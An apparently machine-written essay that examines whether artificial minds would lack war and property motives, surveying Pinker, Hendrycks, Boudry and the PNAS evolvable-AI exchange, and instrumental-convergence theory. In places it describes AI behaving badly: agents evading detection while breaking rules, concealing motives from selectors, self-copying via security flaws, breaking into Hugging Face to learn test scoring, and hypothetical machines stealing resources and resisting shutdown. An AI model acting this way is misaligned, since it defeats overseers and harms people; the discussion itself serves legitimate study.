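# Would artificial intelligence be free of war, property and conflict?

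## The claim that artificial minds would have no wars and no possessions

People have argued since the nineteenth century about whether thinking machines would also fight and own things. Some argue that they would not, because an artificial mind needs no food, has no children to provide for and has no ancestors who survived by defeating their neighbours. It would therefore have nothing to fight over and no use for possessions. Critics answer that almost any aim requires energy, materials and space, so two parties with different aims can come into conflict over these resources, whether they are biological or artificial.

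The disagreement is partly about biology and partly about economics and the causes of war. Much of it also arises because people use the sentence "AI would be peaceful" to make several different claims.

### Aggression as a human inheritance

The British novelist Arthur C. Clarke (1962), in *Profiles of the Future*, thought the idea of malevolent machines almost too absurd to refute. He wrote that people who picture machines as enemies project "their own aggressive instincts, inherited from the jungle" into a world where no such instincts exist. If men and machines ever did go to war, he implied that men would start it. He also proposed something like a law: "The higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He gave no argument for it there, and it seems hard to reconcile with his remark, earlier in the same chapter, that intelligence develops through struggle and conflict.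 He expected machines to supersede humanity and did not regret the prospect.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, added a biological argument that Clarke had left out. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He traces the goals of despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few technological prophets imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. He used the alpha-male phrase again in his essay for *Possible Minds*.

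His 2018 version, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, is more useful here because it covers goods as well as power. He argued that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive, and that an engineer designing a mind has no reason to include those goals. Such a mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He made the same point with jet planes, which fly better than eagles but which nobody expects to swoop down and carry off cattle.

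In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, reached the same conclusion by looking at other animals. They wrote that intelligence arose in organisms because it helped them survive and propagate, goals that are instinctive in even the simplest nervous systems. AI did not go through natural selection, they argued, so it never needed a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance, they cited female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals and live in tightly cooperative groups without a clear pecking order. The males have looser social ties and often fight over females. Orangutans show a similar difference between the sexes. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking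 correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence.

Elephants show that an intelligent animal need not crave rank. They are weaker evidence that it need not compete for resources, since a female elephant with no interest in rank still needs food and water, and in a drought she has to drink from the same waterhole as other animals.

Pinker still broadly holds this view. In September 2026, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that the dangers of AI are real but objected that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander, a blogger who had challenged him to a public debate, replied in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), describing Pinker's letter as a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous after all. In November, Pinker discussed intelligence, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We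 All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). A few days later, the podcast host Michael Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduced him by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, the same question as in 2015.

In 2015 Pinker called fears of runaway computers a waste of emotional energy, partly because he thought AI was progressing very slowly and would leave plenty of time for precautions. Progress has since been faster than he expected, but his point about motives does not depend on its speed.

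LeCun's present position is harder to determine. Some years after the article with Zador, he wrote on Twitter that intelligence is independent of the wish to dominate, and he compared future AI to a brilliant member of staff with no urge to take over. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that, while still at Meta (formerly Facebook), he rated the risk of AI wiping out humanity below that of an asteroid doing so. This low estimate is consistent with the 2019 argument, but he could hold it for other reasons.

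### Goals, conflicts and belongings

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else the agent wants. If a grandmother saves up for a train ticket so that she can see her grandson, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. Here, "pursue" and "want" do not imply feeling, so a chess program can be said to pursue checkmate.

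A *material motive* is a reason to acquire or keep physical resources. It may be a felt need, like hunger, or the resource may be a means to something else, as flour is for a baker who isn't hungry. A *body* is an organism's self-maintaining physical form, with needs it must meet to stay alive. The computers that run a program are physical and use electricity, but they are not a body in this sense. Unlike a person who has starved, a program can be restarted after a power cut.

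*Rivalry* is a situation in which there are not enough resources to meet all the agents' goals in full. Two families who want the same holiday cottage for the same week in August are rivals, even if they are friends and settle the matter by tossing a coin. Rivalry becomes *costly conflict* only when every party likes the outcome less than some settlement that was available, as when a divorcing couple spend the value of their house on lawyers when they could have split it in the first week. *War* is the large-scale, sustained use of force to settle a dispute. A brawl between two fishing crews over a stretch of water is not a war, but it would become one if their home ports armed the boats and kept fighting all season.

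*Possession* is control of a thing, and *property* is a claim to a thing that others recognise and respect. A woman who leaves her coat on a café chair and goes to the counter no longer controls it, but it is still her property because the other customers treat it as hers. A thief on a stolen bicycle possesses the bicycle, but it is not his property. Similarly, a program might control a great deal of computing power without anyone, human or artificial, recognising a claim to it.

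### The argument in five lines

With those meanings, the broad form of the claim goes like this:

1. Material motives come from having a body and from having evolved.
2. An AI has no body and did not evolve.
3. So an AI has no material motives.
4. Wars and property come from material motives.
5. So AIs would have no wars and no property.

This argument is a reconstruction. Clarke, Pinker, Zador and LeCun all defend something close to the first three lines, though they are mostly writing about domination and much less about goods. None of them concludes that machines would own nothing.

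The writer who came nearest to the whole of it did so a century before Clarke. Samuel Butler, an English author then living in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius, and the letter appeared as The Press' *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). He imagined machines as humanity's successors, free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, each with the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". Then he explained how they would manage it. Should the machines require feeding, patient slaves would see to it, and the slaves would be us. Butler's machines are serene because somebody else shovels the coal, which is rather different from needing no coal. (He was not recommending any of this. The letter ends with a call for war to the death against every machine.)

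The five-line argument is valid only if "come from" means "come *only* from". If bodies and evolution are one source of material motives among several, line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2, because a mind with neither could get such motives from another source. Similarly, line 5 does not follow from line 4 if wars sometimes start for reasons other than wanting goods, or if property is useful to agents who are not greedy. Minds without material motives might then still have wars or property.

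### Not wanting power and not wanting anything

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that intelligence does not supply a goal. As Pinker put it, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". A program that plays better chess than any human does not therefore want money, rank or revenge. Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not necessarily produce a desire for conquest.

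The same point also counts against Clarke's law. If intelligence brings no goals with it, it brings no cooperative ones, so a very intelligent machine need not be either kind or cruel. The defenders of peaceful AI disagree about this. Clarke thought that intelligence leads to peace, while Pinker and the Scientific American article claim only that it does not lead to war. In their view, whether a machine is peaceful depends on whoever sets its goals.

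It is a further claim that an intelligent agent would want nothing material. An AI that does anything useful has some goal, which its makers programmed in, trained in or typed as a request. What it has reason to acquire depends on what that goal requires. New Humanist states the worry that a superintelligent system would seek more resources and remove obstacles whatever its goal, a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. The thesis may or may not be right, but the distinction between intelligence and goals doesn't refute it, because the thesis is about agents that already have a goal.

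Pinker's answers to two examples of dangerous AI may be good, but they concern engineering and comprehension, and neither rests on the machine's lack of a body. In 2015 he considered an AI whose programmed goals included "commandeering energy" and which pursued that goal at the expense of human safety. He replied that engineers would have time to build in safeguards and test them, not that a machine has no use for energy. In the Popular Science extract he took up the well-known worry about an AI that is asked for paper clips and turns everything in reach into them, including people's possessions and bodies. He replied that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means, so a system clever enough to do the damage would be too clever to misread the order.

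Pinker also quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam on a superintelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip for itself. To make the chip, it needs factories, power plants and materials from all over the world. Pinker used the passage to argue, reasonably, that such a machine could not improve itself overnight. But the AI in Naam's example also needs many physical resources, even though it has never been hungry.

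### Peace between whom?

"AI would be peaceful" can mean that AIs would not fight one another, that AIs and people would not fight, or that people would stop fighting because of AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) again provides the clearest case. A fictional author in the novel describes, and later rejects, the comforting opinion that people have nothing to fear from the rise of the machines. According to that opinion, no clash of desires will ever bring man and machine to blows, but "Among themselves the machines will war eternally", with human beings doing most of the fighting for them. Harmony with the machines might therefore be worth little to people, since they would still have to fight in the machines' wars.

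Zador and LeCun hold nearly the opposite view. They expect no machine to rebel, but they write that AI will almost certainly become a weapon and that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Pinker was less worried about misuse in 2015. He thought a villain with a robot army would need brilliant, perfectly loyal accomplices and a great deal of luck. His argument is more reassuring about lone villains than about governments, which have budgets and can recruit openly.

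Clarke later hoped that AI would bring peace among people. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), he predicted that machines would make "getting and spending" obsolete, and that boredom would replace war and hunger as the great enemy of mankind. This forecast is about plenty and has little to do with what machines want. In the same essay he joked that the machines might consider more than a million human beings an epidemic and order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ under 150. The machines in the joke are neither angry nor greedy, so even a sound proof that AI lacks aggressive instincts would leave open whether people are safe around it.

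"No possessions" is ambiguous in a similar way. AIs might own nothing in a world where people go on owning everything, the AIs included.

### What would test each premise

Line 1 depends first on a question for biology, which is whether anything besides bodies and natural selection produced hunger, greed and aggression. Line 2 is clearly true if it means only that no AI was ever born. It supports the conclusion only if training cannot give AI systems such drives, as selection gave them to animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks disagree about this, though both argue from evolutionary theory. Even if training leaves no such drives behind, line 3 would be false if goals unrelated to survival create a demand for resources. Assessing it therefore requires tracing how a goal leads to that demand and how large the demand gets.

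Line 4 covers war and property, which may have quite different causes. Its claim about war depends on whether wanting the same thing is enough to start a war, or whether something must also prevent a settlement that both sides would prefer. If there is such an obstacle, the claim also depends on whether machines could remove it where people have failed. The claim about property depends on whether ownership serves greed or mainly spares everyone the trouble of guarding their things and quarrelling over them. Researchers can partly test line 5 by giving AI agents a scarce resource to share and watching what they do. None of the five lines implies peace among people, which depends on what people fight about and how much of it capable machines could make plentiful.

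## Where hunger, greed and aggression come from, and whether training can produce them

A mouse that stops eating dies within days. To stay alive, it has to keep its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt within narrow limits, which biologists call *homeostasis*. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in *The Strange Order of Things* (2018) that feelings are how an animal's mind registers the state of this process. Hunger is the feeling of a shortage, and it is unpleasant enough to make the mouse look for food even when an owl is nearby.

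The philosopher Hans Jonas had traced the need to something more basic, metabolism. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he contrasted an organism with an engine. Petrol passes through an engine without becoming part of it, but food becomes part of an animal, which survives only by continually replacing its own material. A car can sit all winter with an empty tank and still be intact in spring. An animal that runs out of food and stored energy dies, so it has a stake in its surroundings that an engine lacks.

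A computer falls in the same class as an engine under Jonas's test. *From chemistry to cognition* applies a similar test to modern machines. A self-driving car and the software that schedules work in a data centre both settle competing demands, but they do it for passengers or an operator, and neither has its own survival at stake. So the defenders of peaceful AI seem to be right that today's systems lack this source of material motives. But the paper groups corporations with these systems, because they act for their shareholders, and corporations still buy up land, patents and other companies.

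Homeostasis explains why an animal wants enough, but we need natural selection to explain why many animals want more than enough, or fight when they are full. A drive becomes common if the animals that have it leave more descendants who inherit it, whether or not it makes them happier. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of lions. A male often kills cubs that other males fathered, even if he is neither hungry nor malicious, because the mother will then mate with him sooner. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) cites an estimate that such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths.

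An animal's material motives therefore come from two sources, the needs of its body and its evolutionary history. According to *Instrumental succession*, natural selection shaped the intermediate goals of animals with brains to serve reproduction, whereas engineers shaped AI. This contrast is fair but incomplete, because engineers also discard some systems and copy others, which might have effects similar to those of natural selection.

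Pinker, Zador and LeCun all connect dominance with testosterone, but the measured link between the hormone and aggression in humans is weak. A 2020 meta-analysis by Shawn Geniole and colleagues, *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone levels and their aggression, so the hormone accounts for well under one percent of the variation. Giving people testosterone in experiments had no reliable effect. These results concern differences between people, so they don't show what the hormone does to a developing brain or a bull elephant. But they give little support to the idea that a mind without testosterone would lack aggression. Ants give it even less support, because their colonies fight to the death over territory and the workers who do the fighting are all female.

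### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from three conditions the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, and AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones or on a rival's methods, and drop the ones nobody uses. Hendrycks points to web browsers as a precedent. Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

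He also appeals to the Price equation, which gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring or copies an individual leaves, Δz is the difference in z between an individual and its offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how far copies tend to differ from their originals in a particular direction.

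Suppose a kennel has four dogs, two of which bite, and every pup takes after its parent. If the owner breeds only from the two placid dogs and each has four pups, the covariance between biting and number of pups is −1, and the average number of pups per dog is 2. Under the Price equation, dividing the covariance by the average gives the change in the share of biters, which is −½, so the share falls from 50% to zero. If the same four dogs lived on an island where the biters took all the food and had all the pups, the share would rise from 50% to 100%. The equation holds in both cases, so knowing that selection is at work is not enough to predict whether aggression will spread.

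Hendrycks argues that competition would select for selfish AI. He expects companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hold back, so people will gradually give agents vaguer goals, more access and less supervision. He then compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The two behave identically most of the time, but the second can commit a crime when doing so would help and go undetected. Its results are therefore better on average, and a manager who looks only at results will keep it and copy it. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could take minutes, while human generations take decades.

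By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He says an AI often behaves selfishly in this sense when it takes over somebody's job. The definition is so broad that a self-service till might qualify, which makes the conclusion easier to reach than it sounds. Still, the lack of intention would matter little to people who lost their water supply to a machine.

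### Breeding dogs and evolving in the wild

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian on several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes make small differences to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires, for example, are a marginal case because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring.

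AI development is also some way from typical Darwinian evolution. Engineers can redesign a whole system at once, while evolution mostly proceeds by small variations. They also borrow improvements from unrelated systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which systems to keep. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less Darwinian it becomes in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

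Dog breeding satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because owners kill biting dogs or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI fits a broad definition that includes breeding, then predicts the traits we know from the narrower, blind kind. In an appendix, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether an animal will bite.

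The objection shows that selfishness cannot be inferred directly from selection. It does not show that AI will be gentle, and Boudry and Friederich do not claim that it will. Domestication can also produce aggression, as when people breed dogs to fight. An army that selects its AI systems for lethality has complete control over their reproduction, so those systems are domesticated by the philosophers' definition but still dangerous to the people they are used against.

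On their account, a domesticated population differs from a feral one in who controls its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are not yet borderline, since people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models.

Hendrycks could reply that a clever system may work out what its selectors want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that this is nearly circular, because a system must already be somewhat selfish before it has anything to hide. They seem right that concealment cannot explain where selfishness originates. But if a system picks up a little selfishness in some other way, such as from its training data, the reply is no longer circular. Selectors who cannot detect the trait would then fail to remove it, and might even favour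 the systems that conceal it best.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, from ecosystem scenarios, in which systems spread by their own success. The distinction closely matches the one between domestic and feral animals.

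One of their examples of ecosystem selection is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In an essay on their paper, Boudry describes how parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of the parasites. None of these programs had a body to feed as a mouse does, and nobody wrote greed into them. They came to compete for physical resources because the ones that got more memory and processing time left more copies. This is a serious counterexample to the claim that material motives require flesh, at least if a motive can consist in what a system does rather than what it feels.

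Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think a system can do harm this way without being clever. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence. They argue, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to live.

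Boudry replied in July with a PNAS letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He had already set out much of the disagreement in a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he also agrees that selection works in software as well as in living things, that ecosystem selection of AI would be dangerous, and that governments should probably ban self-replicating agents. He accepts the warning that if people destroy most of a population of self-copying programs, the survivors will tend to be the ones that were hardest to destroy, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. He thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, but he expects a long arms race, like the decades-long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

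Boudry disputes how close today's AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought that some current research was edging towards ecosystem selection, and cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites coding agents, including the code they use to improve themselves. Boudry pointed out that the system selects agents to have offspring largely by their performance on two sets of programming tests that humans chose. This makes it breeder selection, even if the resulting agents are strange.

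The two sides also disagree about openly available models, which anybody can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think thousands of users with different aims look more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry compares them to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers shaped crops without any central plan. He adds that breeders with different aims should produce different animals, which makes a general drift towards selfishness less likely. This is a good answer if users know what they are selecting for, but a weaker one for traits that spread because they happen to help a program get copied, such as the ability to hold people's attention.

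A harder disagreement is over whether selecting AI for intelligence could help it escape human control. Breeders selected cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, which don't help an animal escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This shows, as Pinker also argued, that ability does not bring ambition with it. But a better chess program only finds better chess moves, while a better coding agent may also become better at getting out of a restricted computer. Selection can favor that ability even if the agent has no ambition.

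In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stressed that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They conceded that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but argued that it opens the way to ecosystem selection. They also argued that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should act before the evidence is complete.

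In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry returns to the point about outward behaviour. He notes that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged by what they could see, without knowing anything about genes. But dogs don't behave better because they have worked out that they are being judged. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong reasons to build AI systems that understand their own situation, and such a system could tell when someone was assessing it. Boudry also objects that precaution has downsides, and cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as cases where excessive caution did harm.

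Some of this may be a dispute about thresholds. In another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but asked for measurable thresholds, which nobody in the exchange had supplied, so that regulators could tell when a particular deployment had become evolvable enough to need controls.

### An experiment with arithmetic

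*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how breeder selection can go wrong. Each population had twenty agents, which all ran the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Every round, each agent had to solve a problem such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

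In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, mistakes were free, but each token (a short piece of text) the model wrote cost one unit. Output fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included phrases like "Silence is mandatory". The model gets sums right by writing out its working, so the charge on output also penalised correct answers.

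No agent was trying to cheat. The agents did not know how the market paid, got no feedback and had no memory. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which the program removed agents at random, to test the effect of rewording alone. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. These runs give a rough estimate of the second term in the Price equation, the bias in copying. Any such bias was towards greater accuracy, so the collapse in the other market came from selection.

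Boudry could say that people set the payment rules, and that the market that rewarded accuracy produced accurate agents. Hendrycks could say that nobody wanted an arithmetic service that is wrong nine times out of ten, and competition produced one anyway. Hendrycks would have the stronger argument on whether breeders get what they want. But the habit that spread in the second market was not making an effort, which is hardly greed. The agents did not trade, communicate or take anything from one another, and it remains to be shown that a market would breed agents that hoard.

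### Motives from human text and from reward

AI could acquire material motives from its training data as well as through selection among whole systems. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it by people who were shaped by evolution and wrote a great deal about money, revenge and land. Models may therefore have picked up a fair imitation of the instincts that humans inherited from the jungle, which Clarke thought machines would lack.

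Boudry thinks this explains apparent cases of AI deception and blackmail. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he cites Séb Krier of Google, who argues that a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will write declarations of undying love in a romance. Boudry considers the deception no more real than the love, because there is no self whose interests it serves.

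This is a persuasive account of where the behaviour comes from, but the behaviour can do harm even if the agent is only playing a part. An agent that plays a miser while it has access to a company's bank account makes real transfers, and its counterparty loses real money. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. He also notes that AI companies retrain models that behave this way, which selects against the behaviour they notice.

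Developers also train models through reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely, even if the model doesn't enjoy the reward or know about it. A model can therefore acquire habits that nobody intended to teach. If attempts that begin by securing spare money or computing time tend to score better, training may strengthen the habit of securing them. The habit could persist on tasks where the extra is useless, which would be a reasonable approximation to greed.

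Some evidence suggests that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way. Pilgrim and colleagues cite work in which models trained to write insecure code then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. They also cite an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who trained models to win an audience's approval in competitive settings and found more harmful behaviour. Neither result is about acquiring resources, so the case that training can produce greed still rests mostly on reasoning about how reward works.

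### Goals that belong to nobody

Even if training produces behaviour that looks greedy, Boudry doubts that the system has a self that could be greedy. He argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" for two different things: the drives of an evolved creature, which persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, and the narrow, context-dependent target of a digital system. On his account, such a system does nothing when nobody gives it a task.

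Eric Drexler, a researcher whose essay on AI and evolution Boudry quotes with approval, points out that selection in machine learning works on parameters, designs and training methods, and that whole systems do not struggle for survival. He adds that what looks like one AI may be dozens of specialised models that the software starts for a brief task and then shuts down. It is difficult to see why any of these models would accumulate resources for later.

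Boudry concludes that a deceptive language model gains nothing from its deception once it is in use, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is in tension with his earlier essay, which relies on companies noticing deception and selecting against it in the next release. If they do, the spread of a tendency to deceive depends partly on whether anyone notices it. He can fairly say that this is selection by breeders and far weaker than the selection a virus undergoes. But it is still a feedback loop, and it selects against deception only as well as the companies' tests detect it.

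One of Boudry's readers raised a different objection in the comments, noting that AI had been a chatbot a year or so earlier, but agents could now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and the length of task they could manage was doubling about every seven months. The reader expected agents with fairly stable identities and long-term goals to arrive soon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. However, METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and an agent can complete a long task without having a lasting self or goals beyond the task.

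So the trend does not refute Drexler, but it makes his point less comforting, because an agent can do a lot of damage within a single job. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another reader saw a functional kind of self-preservation in this case. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. That is the kind of narrow, temporary goal Boudry describes, and it was enough to lead them to break into another company's computers.

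### Designing a motive

If drives do not come automatically with intelligence, developers have some choice about which ones to build in. *TEVSER*, which offers a theory of how minds represent themselves, attributes the danger to how a system's picture of itself connects to its goals rather than to intelligence or consciousness as such. Engineers could make that connection tighter. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a system's reward depends on keeping some internal quantity, such as a battery's charge, near a set level, which is a simple version of hunger. Kingson Man and Damasio proposed in 2019 that robots with soft, vulnerable bodies might develop something like feelings, because they would have something to lose. So whether line 2 of the argument for peaceful AI is true depends partly on how developers design the machines.

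In *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard took the opposite approach and proposed machines that would learn with human happiness as their reward, instead of any interest of their own. A mind built that way would have no reason to value property for itself. But a developer would have to measure happiness somehow, and the arithmetic market shows the risk of rewarding one thing in the hope of getting another. A machine rewarded for smiles may learn to produce smiles without making people happier.

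Hendrycks also recommends designing the motives of AI agents carefully, but he does not think it is enough for only some developers to do so. If others build less scrupulous agents that get better results, he expects customers to switch to those. Hibbard's proposal would therefore need customers who prefer well-behaved agents even when those agents get worse results, or rules that keep less scrupulous agents off the market.

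## Why a goal without a body still needs resources

Suppose that developers built a machine with no appetites, no selfish ancestors and one harmless goal, winning at chess. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a sufficiently advanced machine of this kind would still try to acquire resources. In a short conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that an intelligent system, as he defines it, takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. A chess robot therefore has a reason to acquire more computers, which would help it find better moves, and a reason to stay on, because it cannot win games after somebody switches it off. More space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) would also be useful to it, because they help with almost any goal. Omohundro warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would steal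 resources, break into other machines and behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess.

He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults, whatever else they want from life, file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could want electricity in the same way, without anything like hunger.

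Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not supply a goal. He thinks an artificial mind's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. But a machine counting sand would need sensors, power and somewhere to store the tally, and so would a machine counting trees. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

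People often accumulate wealth far beyond their needs for the sake of status, mates and influence. Bostrom argued that a machine without these motives could still want more resources, because the value of a resource depends on what technology can do with it. An advanced machine could turn spare matter and energy into faster computers, backups or defences. Even if it cared only about one small patch of its home planet, it could use distant resources to protect the patch and to work out how best to arrange it. If he is right, material motives can arise without a body or evolution, and the argument for peaceful AI fails at its third line.

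### What software runs on

Software runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building on land that someone owns. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of global consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures cover all data centres, so AI accounts for only part of them.

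Needing electricity is different from having a motive to get it. A spreadsheet program needs power to run, but only its user has a reason to keep the power on. An AI whose goal is to translate one letter has no reason to prevent a power cut after it finishes. If its goal is to translate every letter that arrives this year, a power cut in June would interfere, so it has a reason to get a backup generator. Both systems could run on the same chips. Jonas was right that an engine has no stake in its fuel, but a machine can have one if its goal extends into the future.

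### A meadow next to a factory

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which an agent acts in a universe with n separate regions. At each step, it divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's score, or *utility*, depends on the state in which each region ends up, written s₁ for the first region and so on:

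U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. For example, a machine scored only on the paper clips made in its factory is indifferent to the meadow next door. Covering the meadow with solar panels would take energy at first, but the panels would eventually produce more than was used to install them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns more resources than it uses a "cheap lunch".

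Let u be the best score the machine can achieve without any resources from the meadow, and v a score it could achieve in the factory with them. The two researchers proved that if v is greater than u, every optimal plan extracts something from the meadow. They then allowed the machine to care about the meadow a little. If d is the largest difference that the meadow's state can make to the machine's score, the result still holds whenever

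v > u + d

Suppose the machine scores a point for each paper clip and could make 100 without the meadow's energy or 130 with it. If it also scores points for wild flowers, but the best possible meadow is worth only ten points more than the worst, it will still extract energy there. If the difference is fifty points, the theorem no longer applies, and the machine might leave the meadow alone.

These theorems show only that the agent takes something. To show one taking almost everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of m bits, and each bit starts as a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it doesn't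 value one region at all, and the others start with at least m zeros in total, it burns every bit in the unvalued region, or all but one. Valuing a region doesn't protect it either, because the agent then rewrites it to leave at most one 0, and any pattern that people living there cared about would probably be lost.

The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an agent will take a region's resources, however much is available elsewhere, unless extracting them would use up more than they provide. Even ordinary land is a source of energy, since each square metre receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

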